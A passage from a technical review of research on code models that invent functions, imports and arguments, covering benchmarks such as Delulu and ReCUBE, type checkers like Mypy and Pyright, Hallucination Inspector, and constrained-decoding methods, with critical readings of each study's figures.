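4. A difficulty score decided which samples to keep. A sample received one point for each judge that accepted the faulty completion and half a point for each that rejected the correct one, and needed at least one point in total.
5. Every sample ran in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary packages installed. The correct file had to run without an error, and the faulty one had to raise the expected error.
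6. Three experts reviewed the 1,957 samples that remained. They accepted 1,744, edited 207 and rejected 6. The edited samples then went through the container test again.

The third step, adversarial selection, is meant to make the samples harder with every round. Erfanian and colleagues write that the judges' average accuracy fell steadily, but a simple average of the figures they list goes from 56% to 50%, then back up to 54%. The samples clearly got harder in the second round, but the third seems to have undone part of that gain. The fourth step still removes the easiest samples.

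The container test is the strongest part of the design. It runs the code to determine whether a completion fails, instead of relying on a labeller's opinion, and it would reveal if a supposedly invented method actually existed. This makes one sample printed in the paper puzzling. The sample replaces the method `route` with `endpoint` and is listed under invented methods, but the error message shows that `endpoint` received an unexpected argument. A method of that name must therefore exist, and the mistake looks more like a wrong function or a wrong signature.

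### How models complete the code

Erfanian and colleagues first asked 11 models to fill the gaps. Some samples share a gap and differ only in the planted error, so there were 950 distinct tasks. An answer passed if the completed file compiled and ran without an error. The table's last column gives the share of answers whose wording was closer to the planted error than to the correct completion.

| Model | Pass rate | Closer to the planted error |
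|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | 84.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 82.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5B) | 43.6% | 2.0% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 37.2% | 0.7% |

All 11 models are open-weight and date from 2023 and 2024, so the best result of 84.5% is weak evidence of what current assistants can do. The model with that result did worst on imports, with a pass rate of 77.1%, compared with 85.1% to 90.6% on the other types. Erfanian and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer a variable or an argument from the surrounding code, but has to recall which packages exist.

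The paper calls the last column a hallucination rate, and it ranges from 0.7% to 2.0% across the 11 models. The rate counts answers spelled more like the planted error than the correct completion, so it can miss invented names. For example, if the correct completion is `round_price` and the planted error is `round_currency`, the invented name `round_prices` isn't counted because its spelling is closer to the correct completion. StarCoder2 had the lowest rate, although nearly two-thirds of its answers failed.

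The pass rate also misses some errors. A valid call to the wrong function passes as long as nothing crashes, so calling `truncate_price` instead of `round_price` would pass. Some failures, meanwhile, do not involve invented names. For example, StarCoder2 often kept writing past the end of the gap it was meant to fill. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder did this more often than the 3-billion-parameter version and scored lower, at 71.1%, but the researchers do not know why.

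### How models judge the code

In a second experiment, eight models acted as code reviewers. Each saw every sample twice, once with the correct completion and once with the faulty one, and accepted or rejected each completion. The main score is the share of samples for which the model got both right. Scoring the pairs together is sensible because a model that accepted everything would be right on half of the single completions but would score zero on pairs. The table shows five of the eight models.

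| Judge | Both right | Import | Method | Parameter | Undefined variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.8% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 79.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.3% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 46.1% | 58.0% |

Imports were the hardest type for five of the eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, according to the figures in Erfanian and colleagues' paper, although its text says this was true of every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble with methods, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini had more trouble with parameters. Undefined variables were the easiest type for all eight, as expected, since the judge can look for the variable in the file.

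The ranking is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the four models whose mistakes were used to select the samples. The collection therefore probably contains more of the errors that model tends to miss. Because of this selection, none of these figures measures performance on ordinary code, where many mistakes are easier to spot.

A judge's warnings would also be less reliable on ordinary code, where a smaller share of completions is faulty. In the experiment, half the completions were faulty, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 93.8% of those and 1.8% of the correct ones. If a code assistant wrote 10,000 completions and 100 of them contained such an error, the judge would, at the same rates, reject about 94 faulty completions and 178 correct ones. Only about a third of its warnings would be justified, and a programmer might well start to ignore them.

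### Calls to the project's own code

Delulu has a more basic limit for studying the reuse of existing functions. Each sample has to run as a single file, so the researchers discarded every file that imports another module from the same repository. Only about 5% of the files they had collected passed this filter. The shop's checkout file would have been discarded because it imports `shop.utils.money`.

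The benchmark therefore tests models on each language's standard library, public packages and the current file, but not on calls to helper functions elsewhere in a repository. A model could score well on Delulu and still get the names of a company's helpers wrong, and even a low-scoring model could make few such mistakes in practice if it works as an agent that looks names up.

All of CrossCodeEval's tasks depend on another file in the project, but the benchmark doesn't run the answers. XRepoTest, by Le Quang and colleagues, comes closer to combining cross-file tasks with execution. It runs tests inside whole repositories and sorts the failures by error message.

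### Rebuilding files from the rest of the repository

ReCUBE, a 2026 benchmark by Hong and colleagues, also runs code inside real projects. It uses 366 central files from 20 popular Python repositories created after January 2025. The researchers deleted each file's imports and function bodies but kept the signatures and any descriptions. The model has to rebuild the file from the rest of the code, working out which of the project's modules to import and which functions to call. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the 10,785 tests used to check the rebuilt files, and the original files pass all of them.

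The benchmark has two scores:

- *Strict pass rate* = files that pass all their tests / all files
- *Average pass rate* = the average, over all files, of tests passed / tests for that file

If three rebuilt files have ten tests each and pass ten, nine and none of them, the strict pass rate is 1/3, or 33%, and the average pass rate is 19/30, or 63%. A single invented method can make a file fail the strict measure while barely affecting the average.

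| Model and setting | Strict pass rate | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all code in the prompt | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, all code in the prompt | 33.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent that explores with a command line | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with additional tools | 38.8% | 58.4% |

The additional tools show the agent which other files import or call the code it is rebuilding. With them, GPT-5 mini got more files completely right than the larger GPT-5 did with all the code in its prompt. Hong and colleagues had first noticed that, on fairly hard tasks, agents that read more of the calling files passed more tests. The calling code shows which arguments a function receives and what its callers do with the result, which the signature does not always reveal.

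GPT-5's strict pass rate was 45.7% on tests of a file's internal workings but 35.4% on tests that imitate calls from other files. The latter tests check whether other files could use the rebuilt code. They do not directly check how well the rebuilt code uses other files, so the lower score does not show that models struggle to reuse a project's functions. Neither score shows why a test failed, and neither falls when a model correctly rewrites a helper instead of reusing it.

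### Dependencies between files

*DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model knows which files depend on which, a simpler problem that comes before writing any call. Its tasks come from 2,683 repositories in eight languages. In the first kind of task, the model reads several files and lists each one after the files it uses. In one example, `depth_completion.py` calls a function from `vis_utils.py`, so `vis_utils.py` comes first. In the second kind, the model sees only descriptions of the project and of each file, and must propose which files should use which. In the third, it must add a feature that requires changes to several files.

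Each kind has its own score. For the first, the list has to match the reference. For the second, a program treats the files as points in a graph and the dependencies as arrows between them, then calculates an F1 for each:

score = 0.15 × F1 of files + 0.85 × F1 of dependencies

The arrows count for most of the score, which makes sense because the model already has the file names. Another language model grades the third kind by comparing the edited code with a human-corrected version.

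DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average score, 54.3%, among more than 25 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. It put the files in the right order in 88.8% of the JavaScript tasks but only 48.3% of the Java ones, so a model's score in one language is a poor guide to its score in another. On the editing tasks it scored between 37% and 47.5%, depending on the language.

Knowing that one file uses another helps a model look in the right place, but Du and colleagues do not test whether the model then calls functions that exist. A model could correctly place `money.py` before the checkout file and still call a nonexistent `round_currency`. The editing tasks do include calls across files, but a grader rates the edits for correctness, completeness and quality, without recording whether the called functions exist.

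## Trials of checks made before the code runs

Software can check whether a called function exists without running the code or asking a model. Compilers for languages such as Java do this before they produce a working program. Python doesn't require this check, so programmers who want it run a separate tool called a type checker on their source files. Mypy and Pyright are two widely used ones.

### The checking algorithm

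Type checkers differ in their details, but a check for reuse errors comes down to six steps:

1. *Parse the code.* The checker turns the text into a syntax tree and lists its imports, definitions and calls.
2. *Resolve the imports.* The checker looks for each module among the repository's files and the installed packages, then looks for the imported name inside that module.
3. *Resolve the called names.* Every name must come from a definition in the file, an import or Python's built-in functions.
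4. *Infer the types of objects.* For a call such as `amount.round_to("EUR")`, the checker works out the type of `amount` from annotations and earlier assignments, then looks for `round_to` among that type's methods.
5. *Bind the arguments.* The checker matches the arguments to the signature by the interpreter's own rules and reports any that are missing, extra or misnamed.
6. *Compare the types.* The checker tests whether each argument has the type that the signature declares.

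Mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* lists an error code for each kind of mistake, and these codes roughly follow the steps. The table shows which error codes apply to the shop's code, with two more mistakes added, if that code declares `amount` as a `Decimal`.

| Faulty answer | Step that catches it | Mypy's code |
|---|---|---|
| `from shop.helpers.money import round_price` | 2, no such module | `import-not-found` |
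| `from shop.utils.money import round_currency` | 2, no such name in the module | `attr-defined` |
| `round_price(amount, "EUR")` with no import | 3 | `name-defined` |
| `amount.round_to("EUR")` | 4 | `attr-defined` |
| `round_price(amount, "EUR", rounding="half_up")` | 5 | `call-arg` |
| `round_price("EUR", amount)` | 6 | `arg-type` |
| `truncate_price(amount, "EUR")` | None | None |
| `to_cents(amount)`, the rewritten copy | None | None |

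These checks can catch the swapped arguments, which running the program may miss because Python does not compare arguments with their declared types. The last two answers pass every step. One calls `truncate_price`, which exists and takes the same arguments as `round_price`, so comparing names and signatures cannot show which call is right. The other is a copy that uses only Python's own `Decimal` methods, and finding it would take a different tool, one that searches for duplicated code.

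One mistake can also hide another. When Mypy reports that `round_currency` does not exist, it gives the missing name the type `Any`, which accepts every operation. Mypy therefore doesn't report a wrong argument in the call to `round_currency` until somebody corrects the import.

### What defeats the check in Python

Checking a method call requires the object's type, but Python lets programmers leave types out. Mypy's *Common issues and solutions* describes several ways missing types hide obvious mistakes.

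Mypy most often misses faulty calls in functions without annotations. Suppose a shop's checkout code begins with `def checkout_total(cart):`. By default, Mypy skips the body of such a function and reports none of the faulty calls inside it. The option `--check-untyped-defs` makes Mypy check the body, but `cart` still has the type `Any`, so Mypy accepts a call to `cart.apply_coupon()` whether or not carts have that method.

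A missing return type can have a similar effect, depending on the type checker. The function `round_price` does not declare what it returns. According to Pyright's *mypy comparison*, Pyright infers the missing type from the function's return statements, while Mypy assumes `Any`. If a model writes `round_price(amount, "EUR").to_text()`, Pyright can therefore report that a `Decimal` has no `to_text` method, but Mypy cannot.

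Some attributes do not exist until the program runs. A class can define a method, `__getattr__`, which Python calls when code looks up an attribute that the object lacks. Programmers use it to wrap one object in another and forward these lookups to the inner object. If the method is declared to return `Any`, the type checker accepts every invented method on the wrapper. Conversely, the checker may report a real attribute as missing if the program adds it while running.

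Mypy's settings also affect which errors it catches. Many packages lack type information, and the option `--ignore-missing-imports` suppresses the resulting errors by replacing any module that Mypy cannot find with `Any`. This also turns off the check that would catch `shop.helpers.money` and all checks on the functions imported from it.

### Type checkers on real model output

Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how many mistakes these tools catch. They used answers from Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Granite (3 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The tasks came from three Python benchmarks that require public libraries: DS-1000 (1,000 data-science problems, 7 libraries), ODEX (945 problems, 79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems, 139 libraries).

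An answer counted as a library hallucination if it failed with one of the four exceptions from the shop example. This includes some outdated code, such as the paper's example of a call to `tf.Session()`, which was normal usage in the first version of the TensorFlow library. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 8.1% to 40% of responses, but in its results 8.1% is a share of GPT-4's errors. In the results for the three small models, the rate is between 5.4% and 22.2% of responses.

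The researchers compared four checks. The first two, Mypy and Pyright, received type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions with their parameters and types. The third was a model, o3-mini, which judged whether the code would execute. The fourth was a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are acceptable. To build it, a program read each library's documentation through Python's `inspect` module and wrote one rule per function, with variants for optional arguments. After `np.`, the usual abbreviation for the NumPy library, the grammar accepts only names that NumPy has. After `import`, it accepts only modules that exist in the test environment. It accepts any text that does not involve a library.

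The grammar cannot track variables or imports, so it has no equivalent of the fourth step above. In one answer, a model passed an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`, to `CountVectorizer`, a class from a machine-learning library. The grammar missed the error because the code had imported the class directly, so the call did not start with the library's name.

The table shows the share of the library hallucinations that each check flagged. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the six models.

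| Check | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

The paper's main result is that static checks detect 14% to 85% of library hallucinations. That range is for Pyright, and it is too wide for an average to mean much. Pyright flagged 85% of Claude 3's hallucinations on DS-1000 but only 24% on BigCodeBench. The judge was best at detecting hallucinations from the weakest models. On DS-1000 it flagged 78% of Gemma's hallucinations but 26% of GPT-4's, perhaps because a stronger model's hallucinations look more plausible. Newer judges did much better on Delulu's planted errors, though those samples are quite different.

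False alarms were common. Of the GPT-4 answers that Pyright flagged, 50% on DS-1000, 43% on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench contained an error of any kind. A type checker also warns about code that breaks a declared type but still runs. The paper reports 100% precision on hallucinations for nearly every check, but this calculation appears to include only answers already known to contain a hallucination, so false alarms were impossible.

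To estimate how many hallucinations better tools could catch, Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 200 per benchmark by hand, drawn equally from Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite. For each, they recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged it, whether the warning concerned the actual mistake, and whether any static check could plausibly catch it.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | A static check could catch it |
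|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The paper's upper limit of 48.5% to 77% comes from the last column, which gives a share of the sampled cases based on the annotators' judgment. Pyright's 85% does not contradict this limit, because it describes one model on one benchmark and includes warnings that were right by accident. The 19% for ODEX is harder to explain, since Pyright's automatic results for the same four models average 49%.

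The middle column has the least encouraging results. On ODEX, the tools correctly identified one mistake in 25, although the annotators thought the tools could catch most of them. To catch many of the missed mistakes, a tool would have to follow data through the program. In the pandas library, for instance, the same operation can return a single column or a whole table depending on its input, and the two have different methods. Other mistakes are missed because the stubs are vague. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but its stub does not state this, so neither tool reports an error when a model passes a list of pairs.

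Some of the cases above the ceiling come from vague tasks rather than invented names. Vague tasks were the cause in about 37% of the ODEX sample and 34% of the BigCodeBench sample. A typical prompt mentions a "dataset", the model writes code for a pandas table, and the test supplies a NumPy array. The model could not have known which type to expect, and no check of the code could detect the mismatch. The ceiling is therefore probably higher for names that really do not exist.

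### Repairing and preventing the errors

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also asked o3-mini to repair the failed answers, with or without a report from Mypy or Pyright. Repair helped, but adding a report mostly did not help further. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1% with Pyright's reports and to 85.3% without them. The pass rate rose less, from 47.7% to 48.7% with the reports and to 49.3% without them.

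They conclude that hallucinations resist repair, because hallucinations often made up about the same share of the remaining errors. But that share can stay the same even when the total changes a lot, as with the Go errors in XRepoTest. After o3-mini's unaided repairs on BigCodeBench, hallucinations went from 44.9% to 42.7% of Gemma's remaining errors. The share of answers that failed fell from 49.4% to 22.5%, so hallucinations fell from about 22% of all answers to about 10%. The small models' results on ODEX went the other way. Hallucinations rose from 23.8% to 51.0% of Gemma's remaining errors, and by the same calculation their number rose too, possibly because the repaired code ran further and reached the next invented name.

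The grammar can also prevent errors by acting while the model writes. At every step, the system rejects tokens that would break a rule, a method called constrained decoding. The researchers tried this with the three small models:

| Model | Benchmark | Hallucinations, free | Hallucinations, constrained | Pass rate, free | Pass rate, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | DS-1000 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
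| Gemma 2 | ODEX | 5.4% | 4.8% | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 | BigCodeBench | 22.2% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Granite | DS-1000 | 10.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Granite | ODEX | 8.9% | 8.2% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Granite | BigCodeBench | 18.4% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 | DS-1000 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 34.2% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3 | ODEX | 6.0% | 4.4% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 | BigCodeBench | 7.6% | 8.2% | 40.9% | 38.5% |

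ODEX was the only benchmark on which hallucinations fell for all three models, and the pass rate dropped in six of the nine comparisons. The average time per answer rose from 22 to 35 seconds. One task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart of points on stalks. Without the grammar, the model passed the plotting function an invalid argument, which raises an exception. With the grammar, it used only valid arguments and the code raised no exception, but the plot was still not horizontal.

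These results are weak evidence about current assistants calling a company's own helpers. The three larger models date from 2024 or earlier, and each model wrote a single answer without looking anything up. The libraries are public, so their documentation and stubs were available. A type checker can read a company's source files directly, but its success depends on how thoroughly the company's programmers have annotated them.

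### Checks built for generated code

A general type checker gives many warnings unrelated to invented names, and it works best on a complete project. Tileria and colleagues designed Hallucination Inspector, which checks Java code for Android, to report only names that do not exist and to work on fragments of code.

The tool first builds a table from the official Android specification. For each class, the table lists the constants and methods, including inherited ones, with their return types. The check then has two phases. In the first, the tool looks up every constant, class and static method. This exposes `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, the phantom constant from the audio example. The second phase deals with methods called on objects:

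1. Find the type of the first object in the chain of calls.
2. Look for the called method in that type's entry, and report it if it is missing.
3. If the method exists, take its return type as the type of the next object.
4. Repeat until the chain ends. If a method returns nothing but the code calls another method on the result, report a broken chain.

This is how the tool catches the misplaced `setStreamType`, which the builder's entry does not list.

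Tileria and colleagues compared the tool with a model judge, gpt-5-mini, on the 51 migrations by each of the two models. They gave the judge credit only if both its verdict and its explanation were right.

| Code written by | Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Hallucination Inspector | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | gpt-5-mini | 67% | 67% |
| Codestral | Hallucination Inspector | 100% | 90% |
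| Codestral | gpt-5-mini | 50% | 56% |

By its recall, the tool caught 19 of Qwen2.5's 26 migrations with a hallucination and 19 of Codestral's 21. The judge's results imply that 24 and 18 migrations had a hallucination, so the comparison is not exact. The judge still clearly raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 8 of Qwen2.5's migrations and 10 of Codestral's, while the tool raised none.

Most of the tool's misses involved arguments. It follows names and return types but does not yet bind arguments to signatures or compare their types, so it accepts calls to real methods with parameters that those methods do not have. It also did poorly on callbacks, functions that a program gives Android to call later. Even a perfect version would accept the broken migrations that contain no invented name, which were 6 of Qwen2.5's 32 and 15 of Codestral's 36.

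Comparing the generated code with a correct solution cannot replace such a check. Tileria and colleagues calculated CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between two pieces of code, for every migration. With Qwen2.5, the median score was 0.84 for migrations with a hallucination and 0.83 for those without. A single wrong constant hardly changes the score, even though it stops the program from compiling.

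A check can also try to correct the names it rejects. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that imports a Python library, lists its functions, and replaces an unknown name with the most similar real one. The test set was 200 short programs that GPT-5 wrote for the purpose, 161 of them faulty. The tool detected 141 of the faulty programs and repaired 124, with no false alarms.

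The test favored the method because most of the faults were misspellings, such as `pd.read_exel` for `pd.read_excel`, or missing imports, and only 39 programs could reveal false alarms. An invented name such as `round_currency` is not a misspelling, and the closest real name may be the wrong function. In the test, the tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task needed `np.mean`. As with constrained decoding, this removed the exception but left the code wrong.

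None of these checks can detect a valid call to the wrong function. *CodeTD* (2026) instead uses the model's attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each part of the text as it writes. A classifier predicts from these maps whether the code fails to solve the task. In principle, this can catch calls to the wrong function, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial assistants rarely provide.

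### How dangerous are invented names?

The value of all these checks depends on what would happen without them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that very little would go wrong. He uses "hallucination" only for references to code that does not exist. Anybody who runs such code gets an error immediately, and can fix the code or pass the error message back to the model. Coding agents do this on their own. A false statement in an essay has no such test, so the reader has to check it against other sources.

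Willison worries more about mistakes that neither a compiler nor an interpreter catches. Generated code tends to have sensible names and confidently worded comments, which can make a reviewer careless. He therefore advises programmers to run the code themselves and check that it does what they want. By this reasoning, calling `truncate_price` is a more dangerous mistake in the shop's code than calling `round_currency`.

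The ranking is convincing for lines that somebody runs, but an invented method in rarely used code, such as the shop's refunds, can stay hidden. Willison himself writes that he has often regretted trusting rarely used branches that he had not run. The commits that Tufano and colleagues collected show that some invented methods do get into repositories. A compiler would find an invented name on any line. Python and JavaScript lack such a compiler, but a type checker can partly make up for that.

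Some coding agents now include this check. Nous Research's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)* describes how its agent Hermes runs Pyright, or one of more than 20 similar programs for other languages, whenever the model edits a file. The model receives only the errors the edit introduced, which should filter out many irrelevant warnings about older code. Anthropic's *TypeScript LSP* plugin adds error checking for JavaScript and TypeScript to Claude Code.

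A trial from November 2026 shows that a static check can help even an agent that runs its code. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, Liu, Tong and colleagues built an agent that writes Python scripts for chip-design software. The software's Python library makes names available on import even if the functions behind them do not exist. An agent's own test may therefore finish without an error, and the call to a missing function fails only when a hidden test runs it.

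The researchers added a checker that parses each script before the agent submits it. It looks for invented functions, wrong keyword arguments, ordinary Python values where the library needs its own types, and code that silently discards exceptions. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, the pass rate rose from 81.0% to 87.3%, or about ten more of the 158 tasks. The agent ran only once in each configuration, and the results do not separate invented functions from the other three problems. The checker's gain of 6.3 percentage points was larger than the gains from better search (1.3 points) and advice written by an experienced engineer (3.8 points), which were both added on top of the checker. The checker flagged none of the 158 reference solutions.

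Willison's argument also depends on an invented import failing. If an attacker has registered the invented name as a package, installing it can run the attacker's code, and the import will then pass a static check. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes an agent that responded to the error from an invented import by recommending that the user install the missing package, which did not exist at the time.

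In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Krycho accepts Willison's ranking but draws the opposite lesson. Whether a method exists is one of the easiest facts about a program to check. Krycho argues that a model that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so it is sensible for programmers to lose confidence after seeing an invented method.

Krycho's point is reasonable as a general warning, but invented names may be a poor measure of how many other mistakes a model makes. In Tileria and colleagues' trial, Qwen2.5 had more migrations with hallucinations than Codestral but fewer broken migrations overall. Agents also weaken the signal Krycho relies on. If an agent finds and replaces its invented names before anybody reads the code, the programmer never sees them, and a call to `truncate_price` looks as trustworthy as the rest of the code.

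## Trials of tools that restrict or suggest names during writing

A type checker reports an invented name after the model has written it. A program can also exclude names that do not exist while the model is generating code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried this with a grammar built from library documentation and got mixed results. Other researchers have taken the permitted names from language servers, type systems or a graph of the whole repository.

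### How masking works

Let P(t) be the model's probability for token t at the next step. To restrict the choice, a checking program works out which names are valid at that point. It gives each token a value m(t), which is 1 if the token can begin or continue a valid name and 0 if it cannot. The new probability of a token is:

P′(t) = m(t) × P(t) / Σ m(u) × P(u)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, so the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

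Suppose `price` in the shop's code holds `Decimal("2.668")` and the programmer wants it rounded to whole cents. The model has written `price.` and is choosing among three methods. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each name is one token and that the model completes the rest of the call correctly.

| Method | Probability before masking | Probability after masking | What Python does |
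|---|---|---|---|
| `round_to` (invented) | 0.5 | 0 | Raises `AttributeError` |
| `quantize` | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | Runs and returns 2.67 |
| `to_integral_value` | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | Runs and returns 3 |

Masking raises the chance of the right price from 30% to 60% and removes the risk of an exception. But it also raises the chance of a wrong price with no error message from 20% to 40%, because it preserves the ratio between the two real methods and adds no information about which one the task needs. Without the mask, half of the answers would have raised an exception, and a programmer or an agent could have corrected them.

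Masking also cannot get the model to call the shop's own helper, `round_price`, once the model has written the dot, because `round_price` is a function, not a method of `Decimal`.

### Early trials with names after a dot

Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, took the permitted names from a language server. In their Java example, a model has to continue the expression `ServerNode.Builder.newServerNode().` but has not seen the class `ServerNode.Builder`. Left alone, it writes `host`, which does not exist. Their method, monitor-guided decoding, works as follows:

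1. The dot triggers a query to the language server, which lists the object's real members, including `withIp`, `withPort` and `newServerNode`.
2. The mask blocks `host`, and the model picks the token `with`.
3. The program drops `newServerNode` from the list because it does not begin with `with`. The model can now continue with `Ip` or `Port`, and picks `Ip`.
4. An opening bracket ends the name, and masking stops until the next dot.

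The test set had 10,538 prompts from 100 Java repositories published after the models' training data ended. Each prompt stopped at a dot inside a method, and the model had to write the rest of the method. The table shows the chance that at least one of six answers compiled, and the chance that at least one began with the same name as the developer's code.

| Model | Compiles, free | Compiles, masked | Next name matches, free | Next name matches, masked |
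|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 52.4% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 83.8% |
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 60.0% | 73.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| text-davinci-003 (175 billion) | 62.7% | 74.3% | 86.2% | 91.2% |

The smallest model's code compiled more often with masking than the largest model's did without it. The gains were largest for names of four or more tokens, which are common in private code. Masking also added to the benefit of better prompts, raising SantaCoder's compilation rate from 66.4% to 78.1% when combined with the prompts of Shrivastava and colleagues.

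Agrawal and colleagues ran no tests, so the results do not show how many of the additional answers that compiled were correct. Their mask also covered only the name after the dot. In a small follow-up example, the model with the mask chose the correct name, `withIpPort`, but passed one argument instead of two. It passed both after the researchers added a second monitor that counted arguments.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built ToolGen, which trains models to determine when to call Jedi, a Python autocompletion tool. They took about 249,000 functions and inserted a marker before every name that Jedi could have suggested. A model trained on these functions outputs the marker when it predicts that a suggestion would help. Jedi then lists the valid names, and the model chooses among them token by token, with all other tokens masked.

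ToolGen was tested against the same models trained on the same functions without markers. With CodeLlama, it raised the share of functions free of syntax errors, undefined variables and missing members from 49.7% to 72.0%. But the number of CoderEval tasks for which the generated code passed the tests rose only from 12 to 15 out of 176. A system that searched the repository for similar code, with no masking, passed the tests for 19 tasks.

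The gain was small partly because choosing a valid but wrong name early in a line can make the right one unreachable. In one task, the model correctly called `_get_service` but began its argument with `cls`, the current class. The argument should have been `ServiceName.PLUGINS_MANAGER`, and none of the suggestions after `cls` could lead to `ServiceName`.

Both trials used models that are now far out of date. The main lasting result of the trials is that code with valid names can still fail, which also appears in trials of stricter checks.

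### Restricting types as well as names

A mask can also enforce types. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. At every token, the system checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed without type errors.

In one example, the program has converted text to a number called `num`, and the model has written `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` needs text, so the unrestricted model's continuation, `, 10)`, causes a type error. The system searches for operations that turn a number into text and finds `.toString()`. It therefore allows a dot after `num` but blocks the comma.

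When the researchers checked every token in the vocabulary at each step, no task finished within five minutes, so their system checks only the token the model picks. If that token is invalid, the system sets its probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities and has the model pick again. With one small model, the first pick was valid 99.4% of the time.

The restriction reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Pass rates rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. When the task was to repair a program that had failed to compile, they rose by 37%.

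Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same system with the same six models and got the opposite result. The table shows both teams' pass rates on HumanEval.

| Model | Mündler, free | Mündler, with restriction | Biagiola, free | Biagiola, with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
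| Gemma 2 (9B) | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder (33B) | 68.9% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

A difference in design probably explains most of the conflict. Mündler and colleagues kept every unrestricted answer that compiled and used a restricted answer only where the unrestricted one failed to compile, because their system supports only part of TypeScript. A program that does not compile fails its tests anyway, so this procedure could raise the pass rate but never lower it. Biagiola and colleagues restricted every answer from the start, including those that would have been right without restriction.

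The first design also gives the model a second attempt at each failed program, and an unrestricted second attempt would have fixed some of those programs too. The results therefore support using the restriction as a fallback, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the restriction.

In the 2025 trial, the restriction also replaced some compilation errors with wrong results. Across the two collections, it made 26 of Gemma 2 27B's failed programs compile, of which 17 passed their tests and nine gave wrong results. For Qwen2.5, it made 21 compile, of which 15 passed and six gave wrong results. In a project with few tests, developers might not notice these errors.

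### Functions the model is about to write

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the lower pass rates to the system rejecting valid code. In one example, which is relevant to any tool that takes its names from existing code, the task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without restrictions, Gemma 2 2B called a helper, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down the file. This is legal TypeScript, and programmers often write code in this order.

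The restricted model could not call `isPalindrome` because the function did not exist yet. It had already written `is`, which was allowed because TypeScript has a built-in function called `isNaN`, so it had to finish that name. The model then tried to put the palindrome logic in a helper called `isN`, which nothing called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

In the shop, the same thing could happen if a model planned to add `round_total` to `money.py` and wrote the call first. The mask would push it towards an existing function, perhaps `round_price`. That would help if `round_price` did the job, but otherwise it would be a harmful error. The model could avoid this by writing the definition before the call.

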